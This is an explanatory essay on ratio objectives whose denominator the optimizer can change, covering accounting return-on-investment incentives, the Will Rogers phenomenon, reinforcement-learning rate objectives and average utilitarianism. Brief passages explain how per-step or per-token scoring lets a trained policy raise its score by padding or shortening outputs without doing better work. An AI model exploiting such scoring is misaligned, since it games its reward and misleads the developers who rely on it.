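# Ratio and Per-Capita Objectives When the Optimizer Can Change the Denominator

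## What a ratio objective is and how its value can be raised through the denominator

A ratio objective is a goal of the form N/D, where N is some quantity and D is a count or an amount. Welfare per person is a ratio objective, and so are profit per dollar of capital, true claims per claim made, and a language model's error per word of text. Ratios are popular because they let people compare a large hospital with a small one, or a firm today with the same firm when it was half the size. But whoever pursues the ratio can often change D as well as N, and you can't tell from the ratio alone whether it rose because N grew or because D shrank.

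An optimizer here is any person, organisation or training algorithm that selects actions to raise the objective. Philosophers who study population size, accountants who judge company divisions and engineers who train language models have all encountered optimizers that can change the denominator.

### Where the average and the total part ways

When D is fixed, dividing every option's N by the same positive number leaves the options in the same order, so the one with the highest total also has the highest average. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about which populations are better than others, Greaves accordingly treats summing and averaging well-being as equivalent for a fixed population. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, points out that the real population is not fixed, because people can have children.

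Once D can vary, the two rankings can disagree. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, compare four people with an average well-being of 50 and sixteen people with an average of 25. The smaller group has the higher average, but the larger group has the higher total, 400 compared with 200.

Greaves also observes that a ranking for fixed populations doesn't determine which ranking to use for variable ones, and this applies well beyond ethics. A company might judge its branches by profit per employee for years while head office sets the staffing. It doesn't have to decide whether it wants to maximize profit per employee or total profit until branch managers can hire and fire.

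### The marginal-versus-average rule

Take a unit that would add n to the numerator and d to the denominator, with D and d both positive. If the denominator counts users, d is 1; if it measures capital, d is the money the new project ties up. Putting the old and new ratios over a common denominator gives the change from adding the unit:

(N + n)/(D + d) − N/D = [d/(D + d)] × (n/d − N/D)

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the second. Adding a unit raises the ratio only if the unit's own ratio, n/d, exceeds the current one. Removal works the other way round, as long as something remains afterwards (D greater than d):

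(N − n)/(D − d) − N/D = [d/(D − d)] × (N/D − n/d)

Removing a unit raises the ratio only if the unit's own ratio is below the current one. Together these make up the marginal-versus-average rule.

Adding a unit raises the total whenever n is positive, but it raises the ratio only when n/d exceeds the existing average. A unit that is worth something but less than average therefore raises the total and lowers the ratio. *Using Residual Income (RI) to Evaluate Performance*, an accounting text from LibreTexts, gives a standard illustration. A division earns a 20 percent return on its capital, and the company requires at least 10 percent. A new project would cost $70,000 and earn $10,500 a year, a 15 percent return. The company should want the project, but it would lower the division's return to 17.9 percent, so a manager evaluated on that return will probably turn it down.

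The first factor, d/(D + d), shrinks as D grows, so a single addition barely moves the average of a large group. Greaves and Ord consider adding one person whose well-being is positive but below average. As the existing population grows without limit, the loss on the average view tends to zero, while the gain on the total view stays equal to the newcomer's full well-being. But an optimizer can apply the rule thousands of times, so these small effects can add up even in a large organisation run on averages.

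Biologists use the same rule to model foraging, where it isn't a defect. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* describes the classic model of a predator that maximises energy gained per unit of time. The predator should take a prey item only if the energy divided by the handling time at least matches its long-term average rate of intake, because eating a poor crab takes time that could go into finding a better one. The model fits foragers that spend all their time searching for and handling prey, but it fits less well when digestion limits how much they can eat. Whether a ratio is a suitable objective therefore depends largely on whether its denominator measures the scarce resource.

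### Five users

Suppose a service has five users, and the benefit each gets from it is 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

| Who is in the count | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 30 |
| Everyone except the last | 7 | 28 |
| The first alone | 10 | 10 |
| All five and a sixth worth 5 | 5.83 | 35 |

Every change in the table moves the average and the total in opposite directions. Each removal can also leave more users below the average. Removing the user worth 2 raises the average to 7, so the user worth 6, who was exactly at the average, now pulls it down. Removing the users worth 4, 6 and 8 in turn raises the average to 8, 9 and then 10. Each step passes the test on its own. By the end, two thirds of the benefit is gone, and the one remaining user is no better off than before. An average can't exceed its highest value, so an optimizer that can remove any number of users, and has no other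 way to raise the score, ends up with only this user.

### Four ways to move a denominator

An optimizer can remove members, refuse to admit them, pad the count, or move members between groups.

Removing items from the denominator is the most familiar way to raise a ratio. LibreTexts notes that the manager earning a 20 percent return on investment has an incentive to drop every investment that yields less, including those that meet the company's 10 percent requirement. Prahalad and Hamel, writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, called this habit "denominator management" because executives judged on return on investment find it easier to cut investment and head count than to grow revenue. Banks do something similar when they cut assets to raise a capital ratio.

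Refusing to admit a unit affects the ratio in the same way as removing one, but it causes less fuss because nobody loses anything they already had and the rejected project leaves little trace in the accounts. *Divisional performance management*, from the accountancy body ACCA, describes a division earning 15.9 percent whose manager would probably reject a project returning 12 percent, although capital costs the company only 10 percent. Both accounting cases were invented for students, so they show the direction of the incentive but not how often real managers follow it.

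Padding increases D, which lowers a positive ratio but raises a negative one. A penalty of 10 spread over 5 steps gives a score of −2 per step. Spread over 10 steps, it gives −1, even though the total penalty is the same and the five extra steps accomplished nothing. The rule still applies, because an empty step has a ratio of 0, which is above −2. With a reward of 10, the same five empty steps would halve the score from 2 to 1. Scoring per step therefore favours finishing quickly after a success and adding empty steps after a failure.

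Padding can also raise a ratio with a positive numerator, if the added units have a higher average than the current ratio. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, mentions students who take easier classes and get higher grades but are no more likely to succeed in college. If the grade is an average over courses, a student can pad it by signing up for a few extra easy courses.

An optimizer can raise the averages of two groups by moving a member from one to the other, without changing the overall count. Suppose the five users are on two plans, with benefits of 10, 8 and 6 on the first and 4 and 2 on the second. The plan averages are 8 and 3. If the user with a benefit of 6 moves to the second plan and still gets 6, the averages rise to 9 and 4, while the total stays at 30 and the overall average at 6. Both averages rise whenever the member's benefit is below the average of the group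 they leave and above the average of the group they join.

Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, and it has caused problems in medicine. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, on lung cancer surgery, explains how a more thorough examination of lymph nodes finds hidden cancer in some patients, which moves them from the node-negative group to the node-positive group. These patients are sicker than those who remain in the first group but healthier than those already in the second, so survival improves in both groups even though no patient has benefited. Regrouping doesn't affect survival across the whole cohort, because the total number of patients in the denominator stays the same.

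Any of these moves counts as denominator manipulation when it raises the ratio without improving what the ratio was meant to track. A division that sells an asset earning 5 percent when capital costs 10 percent also raises its return by shrinking D, but this isn't manipulation because the company is better off. Denominator manipulation is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim describes the general pattern, in which people react to a metric and their reaction breaks the link between the metric and the goal. With ratios, that link can break even if every measurement is accurate, as in the example of the five users, whose value was judged correctly.

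### Terms from reinforcement learning and from ethics

In machine learning, the optimizer is an algorithm. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next token given the text so far, and training changes the policy by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as learning that aims at higher rewards, where a reward is a score for what the model produced. In the field's older terms, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the model is the agent, its response is an action, and whatever evaluates the response is the environment.

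The evaluator is often a second model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. They then sample answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model and use the ratings to optimise the language model. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the check can supply the reward.

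Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the objective behind these methods as

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, τ for a trajectory (in the simplest case, one complete response), p(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces it, and R(τ) for its reward. J is a fairly safe average because the probabilities always sum to one, so for a given set of questions, training can raise J only by making better-scoring responses more likely. The denominator becomes a problem when engineers divide by something the policy controls, such as the number of tokens in an answer, rather than something they set themselves, such as the number of answers sampled. Some methods divide an answer's loss, the quantity that training reduces, by its number of tokens. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*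 (2026), this favours longer answers when the answers are wrong.

In ethics the numerator is welfare, or well-being. A person's welfare level is a number for how good or bad a state of affairs is for that person, normally over a whole lifetime. Greaves, as most of the literature does, places zero at the point where a life becomes worth living, so a negative level means the life is bad for the person who lives it. Unlike the average view, the total view needs this zero point. If we treat the users in the five-user example as people and move the zero up by 3, their levels become 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. Leaving the last person out now raises the total from 15 to 16, whereas before the shift it lowered the total. It raises the average by one in both cases.

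Philosophers also usually count everyone who has lived or will live, so a death does not reduce the denominator, though it may lower the welfare of the person who dies. Only decisions that affect who is born change D.

### Five positions

The algebra doesn't depend on the units, so the same problem arises in ethics, management and AI training. Parents and governments influence how many people will live, managers control capital and staff, and a training algorithm adjusts a policy that may determine how many tokens, claims or steps are counted. The responses fall into five positions, which can be compared by how they treat the sixth user, worth 5. Someone who maximises the average keeps that user out, while someone who maximises the total lets the user in. A third position is to maximise the total minus a fixed amount for each unit of the denominator, which lets the user in if that amount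 is below 5. The critical-level view in ethics has this form, and the fixed amount is the threshold a new life must exceed. A fourth is to fix the group in advance and consider only how the original five fare. A user who leaves still counts, with a value of zero, so dropping the user worth 2 lowers the average to 28/5, or 5.6, instead of raising it. The fifth is to reject the use of a single aggregate, consider both the average of 5.83 and the total of 35, and look for further reasons before deciding.

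## The case for maximising an average or a rate

Anyone who keeps the ratio as the goal has to defend leaving out the sixth user. Philosophers who defend the average view accept leaving people out in the same way, and engineers who maximise reward per hour design machines that skip tasks with positive reward. The philosophers appeal to fairness and the engineers to scarcity, but the scarcity argument works only for some denominators.

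### An equal chance of being anyone

The best-known argument for averaging welfare comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1953. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, notes that William Vickrey had already reached it independently in 1945. The idea is to ask which society you would choose if you didn't know who you were going to be in it. It runs in three steps:

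1. Moral judgements should be impartial, and people judge impartially when they don't know which place in society is theirs.
2. Someone who knows nothing about their place should treat every place as equally likely. In a society of n people, that means a chance of 1/n of being each of them. Harsanyi's chooser takes over the person's tastes along with their income, and so values each life as the person living it does.
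3. A rational chooser facing a gamble multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, as expected utility theory requires.

The value of a society is then

W = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where u₁ is the utility of being the first person, and so on. This is average utility. Take the two populations that Greaves and Ord compared, four people at 50 and sixteen at 25, and treat the welfare numbers as utilities. The chooser expects 50 in the first and 25 in the second, so they pick the smaller society.

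Dividing by n doesn't change the ranking when the population is fixed, which is why *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) can present the same theorem as support for adding up utilities. The theorem favours the average over the total only when n varies, and only because the chooser is certain to exist in whichever society they pick. Gregory Kavka showed in 1975 that the ranking can reverse without this certainty. Suppose the two populations have no members in common, and the chooser has an equal chance of being any of the twenty possible people, with non-existence worth zero. The first society now offers 4/20 × 50, or 10, and the second offers 16/20 × 25, or 20, so the second ranks higher, as it does on the total view.

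A defender of the average can refuse to assign zero well-being to people who never exist, since it is doubtful that they have any level of well-being. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, point out that the average view doesn't require comparing existence with non-existence. The central question seems to be whether the chooser's existence should be guaranteed, which the three steps don't settle.

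Mongin finds neither the move from impartiality to ignorance nor the move from ignorance to equal chances logically compelling, and considers the second especially easy to criticise. John Rawls thought the chooser shouldn't use probabilities at all. Amartya Sen objected that utility in Harsanyi's theory differs from well-being. It represents how someone ranks gambles, so a cautious person's utility might be the square root of their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a sum of such utilities favours two people at 5 each over one at 10 and one at 0, although average well-being is the same in both cases. These objections apply equally to the total view when it relies on Harsanyi, so they give no reason to switch between the average and total views.

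### Other defences of the average view

Few philosophers accept the average view today, and there is a near consensus that it is absurd. Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, argues that it is the view to endorse, observing that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. If so, one such implication isn't enough to reject the average view without comparing it to its rivals. The total view, for example, implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives.

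Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, gives a more direct reason to care about averages. If we know only that a population's total welfare is enormous, its members may be flourishing, or there may be very many of them with lives barely worth living. A high average rules out the second possibility. It is still compatible with great inequality, since a few extremely good lives could in principle raise the average even if everyone else fared much worse, but a total is no more sensitive to inequality than an average is.

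Grill also thinks that the value of future lives may be collective. On this view it matters that future generations live well, and that there are enough of them for rich and varied lives, but one more unexceptional good life adds nothing. Suppose we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that the population that year will be twice as large as we expected. Grill doesn't find it implausible that the benefit is now worth half of what we first thought. For people already alive Grill finds the same discounting implausible, and this limits how much of the average view the argument can support. (Grill's own version averages within each period and then sums over periods.)

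*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives an example that shows another reason someone might favour the average view. Ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, but on the average view it is always worse. However many people we add at 1.5, the average stays below 1.5, whereas raising everyone's welfare brings it to 2. Someone who thinks that adding enough new people shouldn't outweigh improving existing lives will count this in the average view's favour.

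### Scarce capital and repeated tasks

Managers have more practical reasons for using ratios, which make large and small units comparable and help to ration something scarce. Suppose a firm has $100,000 to invest and can't raise more. One project would use all of it and earn $15,000. Two smaller projects cost $50,000 each and earn $9,000 each. The large project has the highest profit, but the small ones have a higher return per dollar, 18 percent against 15, and together they earn $18,000. Ranking by return gives the right answer here because the firm spends the whole budget. A manager who took only one of the small projects would also report 18 percent on the capital in use, but would leave the other $50,000 idle.

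Reinforcement learning has a well-developed version of this argument applied to time. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) gives the example of a game that pays $1 for a win and costs $1 for a loss. One policy always wins but needs 100 moves, so it earns $0.01 a move. Another wins only 60 percent of the time but finishes in 10 moves on average, so it earns an average of $0.20 a game and $0.02 a move. The slower policy is better for a single game, but the faster one earns twice as much over a day of continuous play if every move takes the same time.

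The long-run rate follows from counting over many cycles. If cycle i brings reward Rᵢ and takes time Tᵢ, then after n cycles the reward per unit of time is

(R₁ + … + Rₙ)/(T₁ + … + Tₙ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives the average reward per cycle over the average time per cycle. If the cycles are independent and identically distributed, these averages converge to their expected values as n grows, so the rate approaches E[R]/E[T], the expected reward divided by the expected cycle time. A problem of this kind, in which steps can take different amounts of time, is called an average-reward semi-Markov decision process. T can also stand for energy or money, which makes the ratio reward per unit of cost. Uribe Muriel and colleagues stress that the policy with the best ratio need not have the highest reward or the lowest cost.

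Suppose a worker's tasks each pay 10 on completion. Half take 2 minutes and half take 20, and the worker can't tell which is which until 2 minutes have passed. Finishing every task earns 10 per task in an average of 11 minutes, or about 0.91 a minute. Abandoning every task that isn't done after 2 minutes earns an average of only 5 per task, but each task then takes 2 minutes, so the rate is 2.5 a minute. Over 110 minutes, the worker earns about 100 by finishing everything and about 275 by abandoning the slow tasks. This follows from the marginal-versus-average rule, because finishing a slow task pays 10 for another 18 minutes, or 0.56 a minute, which is less than the worker can earn by starting a new task.

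### When freed units can be reused

This argument depends on there being another task to start. If only ten tasks arrive in a day and the worker has time for all of them, quitting the slow ones halves the day's earnings from 100 to 50. If the worker instead waits w minutes between tasks, quitting earns 5/(2 + w) a minute and finishing earns 10/(11 + w). The two rates are equal when w is 7, and with longer waits the worker earns more by finishing the slow tasks.

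Dropping an item raises a ratio N/D when the item's own ratio, n/d, is below N/D. It also frees d units of the denominator for another use. If that use returns r per unit, the total rises when r exceeds n/d. The two tests are sure to agree when r equals N/D, so a ratio is the right goal when freed units of the denominator return as much elsewhere as the current average. The ratio becomes a worse guide the further r falls below N/D.

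Time passes this test most easily, as long as work keeps arriving. Capital often passes only in part. The division described earlier was earning 20 percent and turned down a $70,000 project that would have earned $10,500 a year. If the company could have invested that money elsewhere at 20 percent, it would have earned $14,000 a year, and the manager would have been right to refuse. At the company's minimum return of 10 percent, the money earns $7,000, so the refusal costs the company $3,500 a year.

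With users, the answer depends on capacity. Suppose the five-user service has only five places and the sixth user is waiting for one. If that user replaces the one whose benefit is 2, the total rises from 30 to 33 and the average from 6 to 6.6. The person who lost the place is still worse off, and meeting the condition doesn't compensate them. But many online services can add an account for almost nothing. Dropping a user there frees hardly any capacity, so nothing replaces the lost benefit.

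People fail the test in most cases that matter to population ethics. When a couple decides against having a child, no other person comes into existence at the average level to take the child's place. A smaller population might leave more land and housing for everyone else, but the total view already counts that gain in the welfare of the people who enjoy it. If the world always held the same number of people, the average and total views would agree. The average view therefore can't use the engineer's justification and has to rest on something like Harsanyi's guaranteed existence or Grill's collective value.

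Even where the denominator is a scarce resource, a rate can leave out something that matters. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, study machines that maximise reward per unit of cost, such as a cleaning robot that should collect rubbish while saving energy. They warn that a system may achieve the best ratio "by doing useless things", so they keep the ratio as the objective but also require the system to keep returning to certain places for ever. A policy that achieves exactly the best possible ratio may make those visits less and less often, because detours that become rare enough stop affecting a long-run average. Chen and colleagues accept a slightly lower ratio by taking the most efficient policy and mixing in a small, constant probability of following another one that reaches every place.

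### The ratio of expected values and the expected value of a ratio

The long-run rate is a ratio of two expected values, E[R]/E[T]. People easily confuse it with the expected value of the ratio, E[R/T], which is the average of the rates for each task. For the worker who finishes everything, a quick task has a rate of 5 and a slow one 0.5, for an average of 2.75. For the worker who quits, the rates are 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5. The persistent worker has the higher average, although the quitter earns almost three times as much per minute. This happens because averaging the rates gives every task the same weight, even though the slow ones take ten times as long.

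The same choice comes up when the ratio covers one endless run. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) uses the expected value of the ratio along a single run, whereas an older objective by Cyrus Derman divides one expected cost by another. Chen and colleagues also use the expected value of the ratio. They report that when a system can get from any state to any other, some best policy has an efficiency equal to its long-run average reward divided by its long-run average cost, so the distinction disappears in that case. The distinction matters when a chance event can permanently fix the system's course. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever, and a coin toss at the start decides whether each step costs 1 or 4. The expected ratio is the average of 1 and 0.25, or 0.625, while expected reward divided by expected cost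 is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

Ethics has the problem too, because actions can affect how many people exist in ways nobody can predict. Gustafsson and Spears compare two prospects, each with two equally likely states of the world:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, no Ann |
| Prospect B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, no Ann |

Average welfare in A is 1 or 7, so the expected average is 4. In B it is 5 or 1, so the expected average is 3, and A ranks higher. But the choice makes no difference to Ann, and Bob is better off with B, which gives him an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1. Bob's 9 in B comes in the state where Ann's low welfare brings down the average. Dividing the expected total by the expected number of people ranks B higher, with about 3.67 for B and 3 for A.

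Philosophers who want to avoid this result usually consider a third formula, which averages, across possible people, each person's expected welfare given that they exist. This formula also ranks B higher, by 3 to 2.5. But Gustafsson and Spears show that it can rank one prospect above another whose average is higher in every possible state. In their example, the averages are 5 and 1 in the first prospect and 6 and 2 in the second, yet the formula ranks the first higher. Dividing expected total welfare by the expected number of people gives the same wrong ranking, by 3.67 to 3.33. Harsanyi seems to have wavered between the expected average, which he used in his published work of the 1980s, and the average of people's expectations, which he appears to defend in correspondence with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

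## Objections to average utilitarianism and attempts to repair it

On the average view, the marginal-versus-average rule determines whether a new life makes the world better or worse, however good or bad that life is for the person living it. Most of the standard objections apply this rule to cases where the result looks wrong. Some are much stronger than others, and the one that sounds most damaging is the easiest to answer.

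### Early death

Removing a below-average member from a group raises the group's average, so the average view seems to recommend killing people who are less happy than average. The philosopher Thomas Hurka drew this conclusion in 1982. Grill restates the objection without the killing, because killing also has bad side effects. In his version, the average view implies that if someone's welfare from now on will be below average, it would be better if they died at once, even if their life is good and would stay good.

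Whether the objection succeeds depends on what we average. Momentary welfare is how well a life is going at a particular time, and lifetime welfare is how well it goes as a whole. If we average momentary welfare over the people alive at each moment, the dead drop out of the denominator and the objection succeeds. If we average lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives, an early death usually just lowers that person's lifetime welfare without changing the denominator. Grill imagines two people. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other either lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48, because the last decade would have been only mildly good. The early death lowers the average from 70 to 69.

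The problem comes back if we average the lifetime welfare of everyone alive in each year and then add up the yearly averages. For the same two people, the score is 80 × 70, or 5,600, if both reach 80. If the second dies at 70, it is 70 × 69 plus 10 × 90, or 5,730. The early death raises the score because the life with lower welfare counts in ten fewer years. The reply to the objection therefore works only if a life's weight in the average doesn't depend on how long it lasts.

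The exception is when someone's remaining years would be so bad that each one lowers their lifetime welfare. An earlier death then raises the average. Grill finds it intuitive that the earlier death is better in such cases, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should bring it about. The total view also implies that the earlier death is better, so these cases give no reason to prefer it to the average view.

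### Small populations and bad lives

Counting the dead in the average doesn't help when the choice is about who will exist. The average view ranks a population of one person at welfare level 101 above ten billion people at level 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives this kind of case as one reason so few philosophers accept the view.

Gustafsson and Spears point out that the total view also lets one person outweigh everyone else, if that person is happy enough. In this case, though, that person would need a welfare of more than a trillion, whereas on the average view one extra point is enough. Grill has a better reply, which is that a world with a single inhabitant has hardly any culture or diversity, and we may be mistaking their absence for a loss of welfare. To separate the two, Grill suggests imagining exact copies of existing lives, which add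 welfare but nothing new. If the copies seem less worth adding than ordinary new people, welfare isn't all we valued in a large population. Anyone who still objects could give population size a value of its own, up to some sufficient number of births in each period. That would avoid the verdict, but it would add a second goal that rewards a larger denominator.

Now take ten people at 10, and suppose we have to add either one person at −1 or ten people at 5. The averages are

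(100 − 1)/11 = 9 and (100 + 50)/20 = 7.5

On the average view, creating one person whose life is bad for them can be better than creating ten people whose lives are good. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, which Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist formulated in 1995. The bad life lowers the average less because it adds only one person to the denominator.

Gustafsson and Spears suggest, without endorsing the reply, that a defender of the average view can deny that any welfare level is negative. A negative level is one below neutral, and one natural way to define neutral is as the welfare level of someone who doesn't exist. That definition fails if people who don't exist have no welfare level. The average view also doesn't need a neutral level, whereas the total view does.

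The reply is consistent, but if no level of welfare is neutral, then no life is barely worth living, and a defender of the average view can't even state the Repugnant Conclusion, let alone use it as an objection to the total view. A life of constant torture also seems plainly bad for the person living it, whether or not we can compare it with never existing.

This objection is harder to dismiss when people's lives are miserable. Suppose the only person in the world has a welfare of −100, and we add a million people at −99. The average rises to almost −99, so the average view counts this as an improvement, although there is now almost a million times as much suffering. Adding these people is a form of padding, like improving a score by spreading a fixed penalty over more steps.

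Grill concedes this objection and thinks that a life with negative welfare arguably always makes things worse. Grill therefore argues that averaging should apply only to future lives with positive welfare, and that some other method should cover future bad lives and everyone already alive. Grill leaves combining these methods into one theory for later work.

### Egyptology and people nobody can affect

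Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 50. The child raises the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 40, and lowers it if they average 60. People who died long ago count toward that average, so under average utilitarianism a discovery about life in ancient Egypt could change our judgment of whether having the child makes the world better. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984. The reply to the early-death objection strengthens this one, because it keeps the dead in the denominator.

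Gustafsson and Spears note that a defender can insist that the welfare of the Egyptians is relevant. This position is also consistent, but insisting on it gives nobody a reason to believe it.

Tarsney and Thomas work out what such people do to the average view when there are very many of them. Suppose m people exist whatever we do, with average welfare z, and we can add n people with average welfare x. The average changes by

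(mz + nx)/(m + n) − z = n(x − z)/(m + n)

When m is much larger than n, the denominator on the right is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(x − z), the new people's total welfare minus z for each of them. The average view then gives nearly the same ranking as a critical-level view whose threshold is z, the average welfare of people nobody can affect.

This weakens one of the attractions described earlier. When ten billion people at 1 were the whole population, adding any number of new people at 1.5 was worse than raising everyone to 2. If there are also a trillion people at 0 whom we can't affect, adding about 6.8 billion new people is enough to be better, close to the 6.7 billion that the total view requires. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals, is much larger than the present human population. So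 in practice, the average view may let large numbers of new people outweigh improvements to existing lives, even for someone who chose it to avoid that result.

### Repugnant conclusions of its own

Background populations also affect the average view's best-known advantage, which is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears and Budolfson (2021) observe in *Repugnant conclusions* that the usual formal definitions compare two populations with nobody in common. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, if only the dead. In their example, ten people already exist at −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001, whose lives are barely worth living.

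| People added to ten at −10 | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 9 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 10,000 at 0.000001 | −0.01 | −99.99 |

Here the average view favors the 10,000 lives barely worth living, while the total view favors the ten good ones. The larger group raises the average more because it makes the miserable people, whom neither option helps, a smaller share of the population.

The example works only if the background average is below the level of the barely good lives. If the existing people were at 5, adding thousands of people near zero would lower the average, and the average view would reject the addition. Defenders of the average view can also say that it still avoids Parfit's original conclusion, which compares whole populations. Spears and Budolfson reply that people who are dead or far away have no bearing on whether it is repugnant to create many poor lives instead of a few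 good ones.

That answer is plausible, but it doesn't favour the total view. Spears and Budolfson prove that every plausible way of ranking populations leads to some repugnant conclusion of this broader kind, and infer that a theory shouldn't be judged by whether it avoids such conclusions. If they are right, the average view loses an advantage over its rivals but is no worse than they are on this point.

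### The chance of being the only one

An average utilitarian also has to act without knowing how many subjects there are. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, considers solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only subject in the world. Almost nobody believes it, but if it were true, the denominator would be one and average welfare would equal your own.

In Tarsney's example, Ava gives solipsism a probability of 10⁻⁹. She thinks that if it is false, there are 10¹⁸ subjects. That is a cautious figure, since 10¹¹ mammals alive at any time, each living for about a year, would add up to 6.6 × 10¹⁸ over the past 66 million years. Ava can either take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

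| Ava's choice | Gain in average if others exist | Gain if only Ava exists | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give others a million units | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Take one unit | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The expected gain from taking the unit comes almost entirely from the possibility that solipsism is true, which contributes 10⁻⁹ × 1. Taking has a thousand times the expected value of giving, even though giving is nearly certain to do a million times more good. Ava should be selfish here as long as her credence in solipsism is above roughly 10⁻¹².

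Her credence in solipsism probably shouldn't be lower than 10⁻¹². Tarsney suggests giving at least a tenth of our credence to the possibility that our ordinary picture of the world is fundamentally wrong. Most of that tenth should go to possibilities nobody has thought of, but perhaps a tenth of it, or 1 percent overall, should go to known alternatives. Solipsism is one of these, and there don't seem to be thousands or millions of others as plausible. These are rough guesses, but 1 percent is ten billion times 10⁻¹², so they could be far too high and solipsism would still get more than 10⁻¹².

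Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't solve the wider problem. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that the universe will hold 10⁵⁰ subjects over its whole history, and gives 1 percent to a total of only 10²⁰. Helping one person by a fixed amount raises the average 10³⁰ times more in the smaller universe, so even after weighting by probability, the smaller universe contributes 10²⁸ times more to the expected gain in the average. Tarsney adds that we might be able to help far more people in the larger universe, which would offset some of this difference.

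Pruss (2025), in *Combining epistemic utilities*, finds a parallel in averaging the accuracy of people's beliefs. One person's belief affects the average far more if there are few thinkers than if there are many. Someone who wants to maximise expected average accuracy therefore has a reason to be confident that there are few, whatever the evidence.

The problem is less severe for some versions of the average view. Averaging over only the present population, for instance, makes the denominator smaller if other people exist, so the effect of Ava's choice on the average differs less between the case where they exist and the case where they don't. Dividing expected total welfare by the expected number of people avoids the problem, but Gustafsson and Spears's example showed that this formula can rank one prospect above another whose average is higher whatever happens.

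### The reply from observer selection

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Ava has overlooked the evidence of her own existence. It relies on the self-indication assumption, which holds that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible people. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one inhabited planet if it lands heads and 99 equally populated planets if it lands tails. On this assumption, you should be 99 percent confident that it landed tails, because 99 of the 100 possible planets you could be on exist only if it did.

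If c is Ava's credence in solipsism before she takes her existence into account, and N is the number of subjects if solipsism is false, her new credence is

c/(c + (1 − c)N) ≈ c/N

With c at 10⁻⁹ and N at 10¹⁸, this is about 10⁻²⁷, so solipsism adds almost nothing to the expected value of taking the unit, and giving is much better. In general, before the adjustment Ava should give only if others would gain more than 1 + cN/(1 − c) times as much as she would. After it, the threshold is 1/(1 − c), barely above 1. It no longer depends on N, so discovering a billion inhabited planets wouldn't make her more selfish.

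The cancellation depends on the self-indication assumption, which is controversial. If two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers, the assumption makes that theory a trillion times more probable before anyone runs an experiment to distinguish them. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* rejects this objection and argues that every rival has stranger results. For example, suppose Adam and Eve know that having a child will lead to billions of descendants, and they firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Without the assumption, Adam should be nearly certain that the deer will come, because otherwise he would be improbably early among all the people who ever live.

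Tarsney's argument may still apply to someone who accepts this reply. A commenter on *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* notes that the problem returns if you give any credence to a rival of the self-indication assumption. If Ava thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she shouldn't make the adjustment, her overall credence in solipsism is still about 10⁻¹¹, ten times what she needs to choose selfishly. Other commenters worry that the self-indication assumption leads to an infinite population, whose average nobody could change by helping a finite number of people. The reply shows that Tarsney's conclusion depends on how Ava treats the evidence of her own existence, but she could rely on the reply only if she were extremely sure of the self-indication assumption.

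### When the expected average goes against everyone affected

The same mechanism causes trouble in ordinary-sized cases. In Gustafsson and Spears's example of Ann and Bob, the expected average favours prospect A, although B is better for Bob and makes no difference to Ann. Compared with B, A gives Bob 8 points less welfare if Ann also exists and 6 points more if he is alone. The average counts the gain in full but halves the loss, because two people exist in that state, so A has the higher expected average.

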